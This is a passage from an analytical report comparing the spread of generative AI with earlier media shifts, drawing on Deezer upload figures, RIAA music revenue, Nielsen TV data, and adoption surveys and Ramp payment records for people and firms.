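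A better test compares novels' revenue from their first 90 days on sale, including advance orders. For novels with no AI text, average revenue fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genre groups. It rose 35 percent in the eighth group (fantasy, supernatural and horror), where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This pattern is consistent with AI novels taking sales from human ones, although genres differ in other ways. Reimers and Waldfogel found no displacement of authors active before 2023, who have since published more. Both results could be right, because an author can publish more books and earn less on each.

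The comparison with the 2010 reprint boom only partly holds for genre fiction. Output grew before readership did, but readership then grew too, and the sales data up to mid-2026 do not show where it will level off.

### AI-made music

Deezer, a French music streaming service, runs a detector on the tracks that people upload and has reported the results since 2025.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads |
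| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | nearly 30,000 | about 20% |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | over 34% |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | over 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

The first row comes from Michigan Public (2025), the second from Deezer (2025) and the next two from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The figures imply that non-AI uploads stayed near 95,000 a day between November and April, so the AI tracks added to human music rather than replacing it.

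Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the source of the October figures. Up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, and Deezer believes that fraud is the main purpose of the uploads. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be under half a percent of all streams. Because fraudsters use software to play the tracks and collect royalties, uploads of this kind could keep rising even if nobody listened to them.

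Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which partly explains their small share of streams. Sound quality probably isn't what limits their streams, since 97 percent of people in a survey that Deezer commissioned couldn't tell AI tracks from a human one. The upload figures may be too low, because the detector at first recognised only certain music generators. But Deezer also sells licences to the detector, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

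Books and songs are also a special case of generative AI use, because people make them for an audience. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form or shorten a letter is both the producer and first reader of the result. Output from that kind of use has much less room to grow years ahead of demand, so upload counts are a poor guide to how far such use will spread.

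## Sales and survey records: MP3s and streaming

Most readers never gave up paper, but in about twenty years music listeners moved from CDs to files they copied from each other, then to files they bought, and then to streaming. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, tracked revenue from each of these stages except the copied files, which produced none.

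### File-sharing and the pocket player

Napster, released in 1999, let people copy MP3 files from one another's computers without paying. A court order closed it in 2001, but other file-sharing programs took its place. Also in 2001, Apple released the iPod, a pocket music player, and in 2003 it opened an online shop that sold songs for 99 cents. Those songs used a rival format called AAC, so the "MP3 era" included other formats.

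File-sharing shows up in sales records only as lost revenue. American retail revenue from recorded music in 2016 was still half its 1999 level, as Ingram reported in *The U.S. Music Industry Just Had its Best Year Since 1998* (2017). Worldwide revenue bottomed out at $13.1 billion in 2014, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026). Digital listening was spreading throughout those years, but anyone who measured demand by revenue would have concluded that people were losing interest in music.

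Surveys did measure how many people owned MP3 players. Ownership grew rapidly in the mid-2000s and had reached about 40 percent of American adults by 2008, according to Anderson. It peaked at 47 percent in 2010, then fell to 43 percent in 2013 and 40 percent in 2015. Sampling error could account for most of that seven-point drop, but ownership clearly fell among adults under 30, from 75 to 51 percent, as phones replaced MP3 players.

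Ownership surveys are slow to show a decline in use because they include MP3 players that people still have but have put away. The overall curve looks like a plateau at a time when many owners had probably stopped using the device.

The peak of 47 percent is also a poor estimate of how many people wanted to carry digital music. In 2015, 63 percent of adults in households earning $75,000 or more had a player, compared with 26 percent in households earning less than $30,000 and 13 percent of people aged 65 and over. Older and poorer people were still far less likely to own a player when the smartphone arrived, and many of them never needed a separate one. By 2015, 68 percent of adults had a smartphone.

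### Paid downloads

Paid downloads rose, peaked and then almost disappeared. Worldwide, revenue from downloads and other non-streaming digital formats fell in 2025 for the thirteenth year in a row, which puts the peak in 2012. In the United States, downloads brought in 34 percent of a $7 billion market in 2015, or about $2.4 billion (Luckerson, 2016, *Streaming Has Officially Taken Over the Music Business*). Downloads had already been declining for years, so the American peak was higher. They fell another 22 percent in 2016.

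The RIAA's download category, which includes ringtones, jukeboxes and kiosks, earned $272.6 million in 2025, according to its *Year-End Recorded Music Revenue Report*. Songs and albums alone brought in $221.8 million, from 119 million single tracks and 15 million albums.

However, the 2015 and 2025 figures aren't directly comparable, because the RIAA switched from retail to wholesale figures in September 2025, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *US streaming subscriptions hit 105.3m in H1 2025* (2025). Retail revenue is what consumers spend, while wholesale revenue is what music companies receive after shops and streaming services take their cut. The RIAA has converted the older figures in its database, but articles from before the switch still give retail ones.

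Two estimates of the world market in 2025 allow a rough conversion between wholesale revenue and consumer spending. Futuresource, a consultancy, put consumer spending on recorded music at $47.1 billion, according to Advanced Television's *Paid music subscriptions reached 865m in 2025* (2026). IFPI, the international trade body, put wholesale revenue at $31.7 billion in its *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). About $3.5 billion of that came from broadcasters, public venues, film-makers and advertisers rather than listeners. The remaining $28.2 billion or so is around 60 percent of what consumers spent, though the two organisations don't define the market identically.

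At that ratio, American downloads were worth about $1.4 billion wholesale in 2015, and songs and albums had lost about 85 percent of that by 2025. Comparing the published figures directly would overstate the decline, at 91 percent. It would also understate the growth of the whole market. Published total revenue rose by about half, from $7.7 billion in 2016 to $11.5 billion in 2025, but on a common basis it more than doubled.

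The RIAA calls the 2025 total a record high, but it is a record only before adjusting for inflation. The market in 1999 was about twice its 2016 size, and consumer prices have nearly doubled since 1999, so the industry is still well below its CD-era peak in real terms.

Downloads also appeared to level off before falling further. The category fell only 0.8 percent in 2025, but a 33.5 percent rise in the jukebox and kiosk line hid a drop of about 6 percent in songs and albums. The small overall decline was therefore weak evidence that a loyal core of buyers remained. In the first half of 2026 the category fell 12.7 percent, according to the RIAA's *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026).

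### Streaming's share of the money

Streaming services were available long before they became commercially important. One of the earliest, Luckerson notes, used the Napster name, which its new owners had bought because it was famous among file-sharers. The business took off once the Swedish company Spotify attracted a large number of subscribers. Spotify had 15 million subscribers in 2014 and 263 million in 2024, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*.

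| Year | Streaming's share of US revenue | Downloads' share | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 9% | – | – |
| 2015 | 34.3% | 34% | 68% |
| 2016 | 51% | about 24% | about 75% |
| 2025 | 82% | 2.4% | 84.5% |
| 2026 (first half) | 82% | 2.0% | 84% |

The rows up to 2016 use retail figures, and the last two use wholesale figures. The switch lowers every format's revenue by a similar, though not identical, proportion, so it affects shares much less than dollar amounts.

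Streaming overtook downloads in 2015 and did more than replace them. Its revenue rose by about $1.5 billion in 2016, roughly three times what downloads lost. Some of the increase came from people who had been buying CDs, and some presumably came from people who had been paying nothing. Free listening remained important because paid downloads had never ended unlicensed copying. In 2014, according to WIPO, the industry still saw unlicensed music on content-sharing platforms as a major obstacle to growth.

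Streaming's share of American music revenue was 82 percent in every year from 2021 to 2025, but the number of songs streamed kept growing. Americans played 665.8 billion songs on demand in the first half of 2024, 696.6 billion in the first half of 2025 and 732.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Luminate data reported in Sherman's *Latin and country surge in the US* (2026). The latest total is roughly twelve songs a day for every person in the country, and growth rose slightly, from 4.6 to 5.2 percent. Some of those plays are fraudulent, as most plays of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer were, so the true level is uncertain.

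### Subscribers and prices

The RIAA also counts premium subscription accounts, which give unlimited access to music on demand. Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026) lists how many accounts the services added each year, after cancellations. The totals below for 2020 to 2023 were calculated by working backwards from the 2024 total, subtracting each year's additions.

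| Year | Premium accounts added (millions) | Total (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 15.1 | 75.5 |
| 2021 | 8.5 | 84.0 |
| 2022 | 7.6 | 91.6 |
| 2023 | 5.2 | 96.8 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 100.0 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 106.5 |

At the end of 2024, the number of streaming accounts seemed to be approaching a ceiling. A logistic curve drawn through the totals for 2020, 2022 and 2024 levels off at about 106 million accounts, and predicts 102 million for 2025 and 104 million for 2026. The actual total passed 106 million in 2025, even though the curve was based on five years of data near its top, where a logistic fit should be most reliable. In the first half of 2026 the total was 111.1 million, up 5.5 percent from a year earlier.

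The switch to wholesale figures can't explain the rebound, because it affects dollars and not accounts. The account count is also a weak measure of reach, because a family plan counts as one account however many people use it. Either the number of paying accounts or the number of people with a subscription can therefore rise while the other stays flat. IFPI counts users of paid accounts instead and put them at 837 million worldwide in 2025. That total grew by 94 million in 2022, 77 million in 2023, 84 million in 2024 and 73 million in 2025. This slowdown was much gentler than the American one up to 2024.

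A service that runs short of new subscribers can still raise revenue by charging existing ones more. Spotify raised its American price from $10.99 to $11.99 a month in July 2024 and to $12.99 in February 2026. Futuresource describes services across developed markets turning to higher prices and more expensive tiers as they run out of new customers. Luckerson predicted in 2016 that access to music would become more expensive.

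The RIAA's figures support the price explanation less strongly than the industry's commentary does. In 2025 premium revenue rose 6.8 percent and the number of accounts rose 6.5 percent, so music companies received only 0.3 percent more per account ($55.22 against $55.07), even though Spotify's first price increase was in force all year. With inflation at 2.7 percent, revenue per account fell in real terms.

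Price contributed more to revenue growth in the first half of 2026, when Spotify, YouTube Music and Amazon Music Unlimited all charged more than a year earlier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Premium subscription streaming generated $3.1B for rightsholders in the US* (2026). Revenue per account rose 2.1 percent, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the 7.8 percent growth in premium revenue. Revenue per account may have risen so much less than advertised prices because some plans are discounted and the RIAA counts trials as subscriptions.

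Worldwide, the number of paying users grew by 9.6 percent in 2025 and subscription revenue by 8.8 percent, so revenue per paying user fell slightly. This is probably because many of the new users live in countries where subscriptions are cheap.

Premium subscription revenue in the United States grew nearly 7 percent in 2025 and accounted for all of the growth in streaming revenue. Revenue fell slightly for free services with advertising, limited subscriptions and digital radio. A single curve for streaming revenue therefore combines one growing category with three shrinking ones.

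### Why vinyl came back

Revenue from vinyl records has grown every year since 2007. In 2025 it reached $1.04 billion in the United States, nearly half of vinyl revenue worldwide, from sales of 46.8 million records. It rose another 17.7 percent in the first half of 2026. The revival was several years old when streaming was still 9 percent of the market, so streaming can't have started it and didn't stop it.

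In the RIAA's *Paid Subscriptions Reach $6.4 Billion, 55.3% of Total US Revenue* (2026), its head, Mitch Glazier, described vinyl as both "a listening experience and collectable art". The RIAA is a trade body with an interest in promoting its products, but prices support at least the "collectable art" part. In 2025 music companies earned about $22 on each vinyl album, $11 on each CD and $7 on each downloaded album. People who pay three times as much for vinyl as for a download of the same recording are buying something besides the sound. A subscription already lets them hear almost any album, so they no longer need the record to hear the music.

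Vinyl sales also depend heavily on popular artists. Taylor Swift's *The Life of a Showgirl* sold more than 1.6 million vinyl copies in the United States in 2025, equivalent to almost half of that year's increase in units. Without it, vinyl's nineteenth year of growth would have been much weaker. Vinyl revenue had fallen by 1 percent in the first half of the year.

Revenue from CDs, which most people in the industry had written off, also rose in the first half of 2026, by 58.6 percent to $171 million, after falling 7.8 percent in 2025. Reuters credited CDs with helping the whole market grow (*CDs make a comeback, boosting US recorded music revenue*, carried by Interaksyon, 2026). Vinyl, CDs and other physical formats together supplied 39 percent of the market's growth in that half-year. The comparison is with a poor first half of 2025, however, and six months is far too short to establish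 a revival.

Downloads have not recovered as vinyl has. A download serves the same purpose as a stream but offers less choice and, unlike a record, no physical object, so streaming subscribers had little reason to buy one. This suggests that old formats need to offer something the new one doesn't to survive, as printed books do. But vinyl's recovery is small compared with what it lost to CDs and later formats, and it brings in 9 percent of American music revenue against streaming's 82 percent.

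### Streaming on television

Video streaming followed music by several years. Nielsen, the audience measurement company, publishes a monthly breakdown of the time Americans spend watching on television sets. In May 2021, the first month it covers, streaming had 26 percent of that time and broadcast and cable channels together had 64 percent, according to StreamTV Insider's *Streaming surpasses broadcast, cable for first time in monthly US TV usage* (2025). In May 2025 streaming passed broadcast and cable combined, with 44.8 percent to their 44.2. A year later it had 48.6 percent, according to Nielsen (2026).

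Comparing the same month each year avoids seasonal swings from school holidays and sport. On that basis, streaming's share of television viewing rose about 4.7 points a year between 2021 and 2025 and 3.8 points in the latest year, a mild slowdown at most. *Streaming Reaches Historic TV Milestone* (Nielsen, 2025) reports that time spent streaming rose 71 percent over the first four years, almost exactly the same percentage as its share. Total television viewing must therefore have stayed about the same, and nearly all of streaming's growth replaced cable and broadcast viewing.

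A medium's share can also rise while its use falls. Streaming's share of US TV time rose 0.6 points from July to August 2026, reaching 49.6 percent, but people spent 3.2 percent less time on it, as Rijo explained in *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (2026). Total viewing fell faster, by 4.4 percent, after the football World Cup ended and children went back to school.

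The shares of individual services fluctuate far more than streaming's total share. NBC's Peacock dropped from 2.6 to 1.6 percent of viewing in August when it lost the World Cup and a popular dating show. YouTube, at 15.8 percent, had more than twice Netflix's share. August was the last month on Nielsen's existing method, so anyone who combines later figures with this series may mistake a change in measurement for a change in viewing.

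### A forecast from 2008

In 2008, CD sales were falling and download sales had been climbing since Apple opened its iTunes Store. A forecaster would naturally have expected downloads to keep growing, replace most CD sales and then level off.

A forecast of download revenue made in 2008 would have looked good for about four years, then been wrong about both the level and the direction. Better data on downloads wouldn't have helped much, because the decline came from streaming, which existed in 2008 but was still too small to stand out in the revenue figures.

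A forecast of MP3 player ownership would have been more accurate. Ownership was already around 40 percent in 2008, and predicting that it would stay there would have been within seven percentage points of every figure Pew published up to 2015. But that forecast would have been nearly useless to a record company, because it would have implied that most Americans had no interest in carrying digital music, when they were about to carry it on their phones.

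Digital listening as a whole was the best of these units to forecast. Downloads and streaming together rose from 68 percent of American music revenue in 2015 to about 84 percent in 2025 and 2026, and the number of songs played is still growing. A forecaster who expected most listening to become digital would have been right, whichever format became dominant.

The forecast that listening would go digital was correct but vague, because it didn't cover who would be paid or how much. Revenue from digital listening depended on whether people copied songs for free, bought them for 99 cents or paid a monthly fee, and these arrangements led to a long slump and then a long recovery. An investor who correctly predicted digital listening could still have lost money on download stores.

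The right unit is also much easier to choose in hindsight. In 2008 a sensible forecaster could have described the job as building a personal collection of songs, which people had gone on doing as formats changed from records to CDs to shared files and downloads. That forecaster would have expected people to keep collecting, and would have missed that most of them were about to stop.

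## What surveys show about generative AI use

Surveys of generative AI also differ in the unit they count. Pollsters and statistics offices have counted adults who use ChatGPT, adults who use any chatbot, workers who use generative AI on the job, and firms that use AI of any kind. Their results from late 2025 and the first half of 2026 range from 17 to 78 percent, so nobody can put them on one curve. Changes within a single survey are better evidence of where use is heading, provided the question stays the same.

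### Adults

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, drawing them from a standing panel and weighting the answers to represent all adults. Forty-nine percent said they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33 percent in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Pew has yearly figures for ChatGPT alone, which *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) breaks down by age.

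| Adults who say they ever use ChatGPT (%) | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 18 | 33 | 21 | 13 | 4 |
| 2024 | 23 | 43 | 27 | 17 | 6 |
| 2025 | 34 | 58 | 41 | 25 | 10 |
| 2026 | 44 | 61 | 55 | 37 | 19 |

Use among people under 30 rose 15 points between 2024 and 2025 but only three points in the following year. Use kept rising in every older group. It increased by 14 points for the second year running among people aged 30 to 49, went from 25 to 37 percent among those aged 50 to 64, and nearly doubled among those 65 and over. Given their share of the population, people aged 50 and over accounted for about half of the latest ten-point national rise.

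The three-point change among young adults is imprecise. If people under 30 made up a fifth of the sample, or about 1,000 respondents, and the 2025 poll was of similar size, the margin of error on the change would be a little over four points. Their use could have been flat or risen by seven points, but even a seven-point rise would be a sharp slowdown from the earlier 15-point rise.

The change in Pew's question is a bigger worry. From 2023 to 2025 Pew asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" and asked only people who had heard at least a little about it. In 2026 the question also covered other chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back should answer yes to the old question. Pew describes its results as the share who "ever use" ChatGPT, and if the 2026 question used that wording, people who had tried it and stopped could answer no. That would lower the new figure, most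 of all among young adults, because more of them had already tried it.

Some young people may also have moved to a rival product. Pew Research Center's *Adults under 50 are most likely to use chatbots* (2026) reports that use of chatbots in general rose across age groups between 2024 and 2026. But the comparison has no 2025 figure, so it can't show whether growth among the young slowed in the second year.

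Asking about generative AI rather than chatbots gives a higher figure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), a tracker that compiles other researchers' surveys, puts use of generative AI at work or in personal life at 62 percent in May 2026 and rising steadily. Part of the 13-point gap with Pew's chatbot figure probably comes from age. One of the tracker's main sources, the Real-Time Population Survey, ran a wave that month and covers only people aged 18 to 64. Without people over 64, Pew's ChatGPT figure would be about 51 percent instead of 44. "Generative AI" also includes image generators and coding tools, which some people wouldn't call chatbots.

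The two sources differ much more on how often people use it. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) found that 24 percent of all adults, or half of chatbot users, use chatbots at least about once a day. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. Both findings get shortened to "about a quarter use it daily", but Pew's figure is a quarter of adults and Stanford's is a quarter of users. Respondents may also be interpreting the answers differently, since someone who uses a chatbot every working day but not at weekends could reasonably choose "about once a day" and also deny using it "every day".

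ChatGPT reaches a larger share of people under 30 than of those aged 30 to 49, but the younger group clearly doesn't lead in daily chatbot use. Pew found that 31 percent of people under 30 use chatbots daily, against 34 percent of those aged 30 to 49, a difference small enough to be chance. These figures cover a single year, so they can't show whether daily use among young adults is still rising now that growth in reach among them has slowed.

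### Workers

The best-documented survey of workers is the Real-Time Population Survey, which has asked about generative AI since August 2024. Every quarter, the survey company Qualtrics collects about 5,000 online responses from Americans aged 18 to 64, paying them a few dollars each. The researchers copy questions from the government's main employment survey and weight the answers to match it on age, education, income, occupation and other characteristics (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*).

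People who join online panels for small payments may be more at ease with software than the average worker, which would raise the estimate of use. The researchers' main defence is that their early figures for ChatGPT use agreed with other surveys, including one that recruited people by postal address and covered households without internet access. Those surveys date from 2024, however, so the agreement is weak evidence that the panel still matches the population in 2026.

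*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, put work-related use at about 41 percent in November 2025, with the strongest growth in the latest quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43 percent of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. The Office for National Statistics put the UK figure at around 36 percent.

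The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks three surveys of generative AI use at work. The Real-Time Population Survey and the polling company Gallup both show use rising towards 50 percent, while a survey by the economist Jonathan Hartley and co-authors shows it falling.

The difference between the surveys probably isn't due to their dates. The version of Hartley's paper that the lab cites is from January 2026, so the fall had happened by then, and the Real-Time Population Survey recorded its fastest growth in late 2025. Chance doesn't explain the growth well either. Each wave has about 3,500 employed respondents with a usable occupation, which gives a margin of error of roughly two points, and the rise from 41 percent towards 50 is much larger than that.

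A change in the mix of jobs in a survey's sample could change the measured rate of AI use. Bick and colleagues found that use was above 70 percent in one occupation out of six and below 20 percent in one out of five. If a tenth of the sample shifted from an occupation at 20 percent to one at 70 percent between two waves, the total would rise by five points even if use within each occupation stayed the same. Weighting by occupation, as the Real-Time Population Survey does, removes most of that effect.

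Survey results also depend on wording. The share of people who say they currently use generative AI can fall as some give it up, but the share who say they have ever used it should hardly ever fall. As companies build AI into email and word processors, workers may stop thinking of it as a separate tool. The Stanford lab warns that self-reports can miss these embedded uses, so a survey could show a decline while actual use was rising.

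The decline in Hartley's survey could also be real, perhaps the start of a saddle. The evidence for growth is stronger, because two organisations measured it separately and one of them has published detailed checks of its sample. But three surveys of the same workforce should at least agree on whether use is rising or falling, and their disagreement is a reason to distrust any precise growth rate.

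Even on the higher estimates, generative AI use at work is limited. Bick and colleagues listed the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation, then asked which ones the worker performs and which of those they regularly do with generative AI. Two in five tasks had adoption above 20 percent, and none was above 70 percent. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use it, so people doing nearly the same job differ a good deal in whether they use it. Experienced users apply it to more tasks, and the researchers suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then extend it to other work. If they are right, workplace use would keep growing for some time after new users stopped signing up.

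### Teachers and students

Teachers are the clearest case of a group in which the share using AI has stopped rising. The share who use AI tools at least a little went from 34 percent in December 2023 to 61 percent in July 2025, according to surveys by the research arm of Education Week (2026), a newspaper for American schools. Langreo (2026) reported in November 2026 that use had held steady over the past year (*Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*). Gallup found a similar level in a separate survey, in which 59 percent of schoolteachers and other educators had used AI tools in the last school year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*).

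HMH's *The educator confidence report findings you might have scrolled past* (2026) contradicts this, reporting that 80 percent of 1,200 American educators now use AI tools in their work, up from 67 percent a year earlier and 10 percent in 2023. HMH publishes teaching materials, so it has a stake in the results. Its figures also start far below Education Week's for 2023 and end far above Education Week's for 2025, so a looser definition of "use" can't explain the whole difference. Two surveys that found use near 60 percent, neither from a company selling to schools, are better evidence than this one.

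It is harder to establish why use stopped at about 60 percent. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026, 82 percent had received no formal guidance on using AI in their work, and 34 percent had received no guidance of any kind. Training had spread as use climbed, though. Education Week reported that half of teachers had attended at least one session on AI by autumn 2025, and a director at ISTE+ASCD, a non-profit that trains teachers, credited the training with some of the earlier jump in use. Use may therefore have levelled off because every teacher willing to experiment without help had already done so. It may equally be that the remaining teachers have looked at the tools and don't want them. More training would raise use in the first case but not in the second, and a survey of use alone can't show which is true.

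Students show a similar split between those who started early and those who started late. The share of students using AI for homework rose from 48 to 62 percent between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026), based on a nationally representative panel run by RAND, a research institute. Middle and high school students accounted for most of the rise, while use among college students was relatively steady. The steady use among college students fits with the slowdown that Pew, using a different question and panel, found among adults under 30, many of whom are college students.

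### Firms in the United States

The U.S. Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The share using it stayed between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, ending at 19.8 percent, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

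Figures from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable because the bureau changed its question. It had asked about using AI "in producing goods or services", which left out chores such as drafting emails. The new question covers use "in any business function".

Growth seems to have slowed, though the change in the survey question makes it hard to say by how much. Allen calculated that the adoption rate grew 68 percent in the year to September 2025 under the old question. Under the new question, it rose from about 18 percent around the turn of the year to just under 20 percent in early May, equivalent to roughly 30 percent growth over a full year. Light uses such as email may follow a different path from uses in production.

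The growth since December came from firms with at least 20 employees. The rate did not change significantly among smaller firms, which are the great majority of American businesses, or in two sectors with high use, information (39.7 percent) and finance (33.9 percent). Five months is a short time to detect a change in a single sector, so these results are compatible with slow growth or none.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a paper by Census Bureau researchers based on a supplement to the same survey, found that 57 percent of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. It also found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms reported using it in a business function. Some employees are evidently using AI in companies that don't count themselves as users.

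### Firms in the United Kingdom

For *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. They repeated the survey with 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). The share using at least one AI technology doubled from 16 to 32 percent (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*).

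In 2025, 51 percent of businesses said AI was not relevant to them, but a year later 38 percent said so. Only 5 percent of businesses in 2025 were planning to introduce AI, yet the share using it rose by 16 points over the next year. Firms' statements about their own needs were therefore a poor guide to short-term adoption, and they are an even weaker guide to where it will level off.

ONS surveys show a longer rise in AI use, from around 12 percent of businesses with ten or more employees in September 2023 to around 35 percent in June 2026. The ONS has also tried to measure intensity by counting how many kinds of AI technology each user has, and that average rose only from about 1.4 to about 1.6. The count is a crude measure, as the ONS concedes, since a firm that goes from one chatbot account to a thousand still has one technology. Direct questions about intensity are too new to show a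 trend, but they also suggest limited use within firms. Of the businesses using AI, 10 percent said they use it extensively, and 15 percent said more than half of their staff use it in their daily work.

AI use has risen among small firms in Britain, while it has been flat among small American firms. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Etheridge and Morais, 2026) uses a British Chambers of Commerce survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized firms and reports that over half were using AI in early 2026, up from around a third in 2025. Firms that answer a business association's survey may be keener on AI than most, so the rise is more informative than the level.

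### What executives report and expect

The highest figures come from senior executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. About nine in ten said AI had so far not affected their firm's employment or productivity.

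| Survey | Firms covered | Period | Share using AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. Census Bureau | US, all sizes | Dec 2025 – May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 78% |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | UK | Jan – Apr 2026 | 32% |
| ONS | UK, ten or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
| Etheridge and Morais | UK, small and medium | early 2026 | over half |
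| Yotzov and colleagues | UK | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 71% |

Allen attributes most of the variation to differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis. Some surveys count every firm equally, while others weight firms by employment, so that a bank counts for more than a corner shop. The 78 percent for the United States is probably weighted by employment, because Allen reports the same number as the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI. But when the Census researchers weighted their own survey by employment, the figure rose only from 18 to 32 percent, still 46 points lower.

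Firm size doesn't explain the British gap either. The ONS found that 49 percent of UK businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, well below the 71 percent that executives reported for British firms in general. The ONS suggests that executives take a broader, top-down view of whether AI is used anywhere in the company. That seems likely, and the Census question would also exclude occasional users because it covers only two weeks. Executives who use chatbots themselves may be more likely to say that their firm does, and firms that use AI may be more likely to join the panel.

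Executives' forecasts do suggest a plateau. Seventy-five percent expected their firms to use some form of AI in the next three years, six points more than already did. In a later round, conducted in seven countries between May and July 2026, a net 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some, and firms in most of the countries forecast a decrease in generative AI use specifically, according to the Stanford lab.

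Firms' forecasts have a short and poor record, however. British firms in 2025 foresaw about a third of the growth that followed, while American firms overestimated growth. The Census researchers found that around the turn of 2026 American firms expected adoption to rise from 18 to 22 percent within six months, but by early May it had reached 19.8 percent. The executives also expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, though almost none of them had seen any effect in the last three. They are forecasting that the share of firms using AI will nearly level off while the firms that use it benefit considerably more.

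### Where reach has flattened

The evidence for a plateau is good for schoolteachers and fair for American college students and adults under 30, where a change in the survey question leaves real doubt. Use at small American firms was flat for five months, which is too short a period to be strong evidence. Use grew among adults over 30, school pupils, British firms and larger American firms. Two of three surveys also show growth among workers in general.

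None of the flat stretches has lasted much more than a year, and even the five-year plateau in e-book reading ended with a modest rise. The 61 percent of under-30s who use ChatGPT leaves out those who use only other generative AI tools. The Stanford tracker's 62 percent is an average over adults of many ages, and younger people are more likely to be users, so the share of under-30s who use any generative AI is probably well above 62 percent.

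## What payment records and user counts show about generative AI

Surveys depend on what people remember and how they interpret the question. Payment records avoid both problems, but they cover only the customers of the company that keeps them. The main series of payment records for American businesses comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and software for paying bills.

### How Ramp counts an adopter

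Each month, Ramp calculates the share of its customers that paid for an AI product or service. Its software identifies these payments from merchant names and the itemised lines on receipts and invoices. A payment of any size counts, so a law firm with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a software company that spends a million dollars on tokens. The index leaves out firms that use only free tools or their staff's personal accounts. It also misses AI features built into other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

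In March 2026, 50.4 percent of businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI, while 18.9 percent of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey were using it. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) attributes the gap to Ramp's use of purchase records instead of survey answers and to its customers being more "tech-forward" than typical businesses.

The second reason probably matters more, and the mix of industries and firm sizes on Ramp can't account for it. In September 2026, 79.9 percent of Ramp's customers in the information sector paid for AI, about twice the Census rate for that sector in the spring. Hotels and restaurants, the lowest sector on Ramp, were at 33 percent, well above the Census figure for all firms. Among Ramp's customers, 50.0 percent of businesses with fewer than 25 employees paid for AI, compared with 62.5 percent of those with 25 to 99 and 65.7 percent of larger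 ones. Since the overall rate was 55.9 percent, businesses with fewer than 25 employees must make up between 53 and 62 percent of the sample. They make up a larger share of American firms, but even if the sample consisted entirely of these small businesses, the rate would be 50 percent.

Firms that choose Ramp therefore seem keener on AI than similar firms that don't. Ramp (2025) called this criticism fair when it launched the index, but replied that its figures could still be too low because they leave out free tools and personal accounts. That is a good argument about Ramp's own customers, but it supports few conclusions about American businesses in general. The index is more useful for its trend than for its level, and even the trend needs some care, because the sample grew from about 30,000 businesses in spring 2025 to more than 85,000 in autumn 2026.

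### Two plateaus that ended

| Month | Share of Ramp's customers paying for AI |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 41.3% |
| July 2025 | 43.3% |
| August 2025 | 44.5% |
| September 2025 | 43.8% |
| October 2025 | 44.8% |
| November 2025 | 45% |
| March 2026 | 50.4% |
| July 2026 | 56% (as first published) |
| August 2026 | 55.2% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% |

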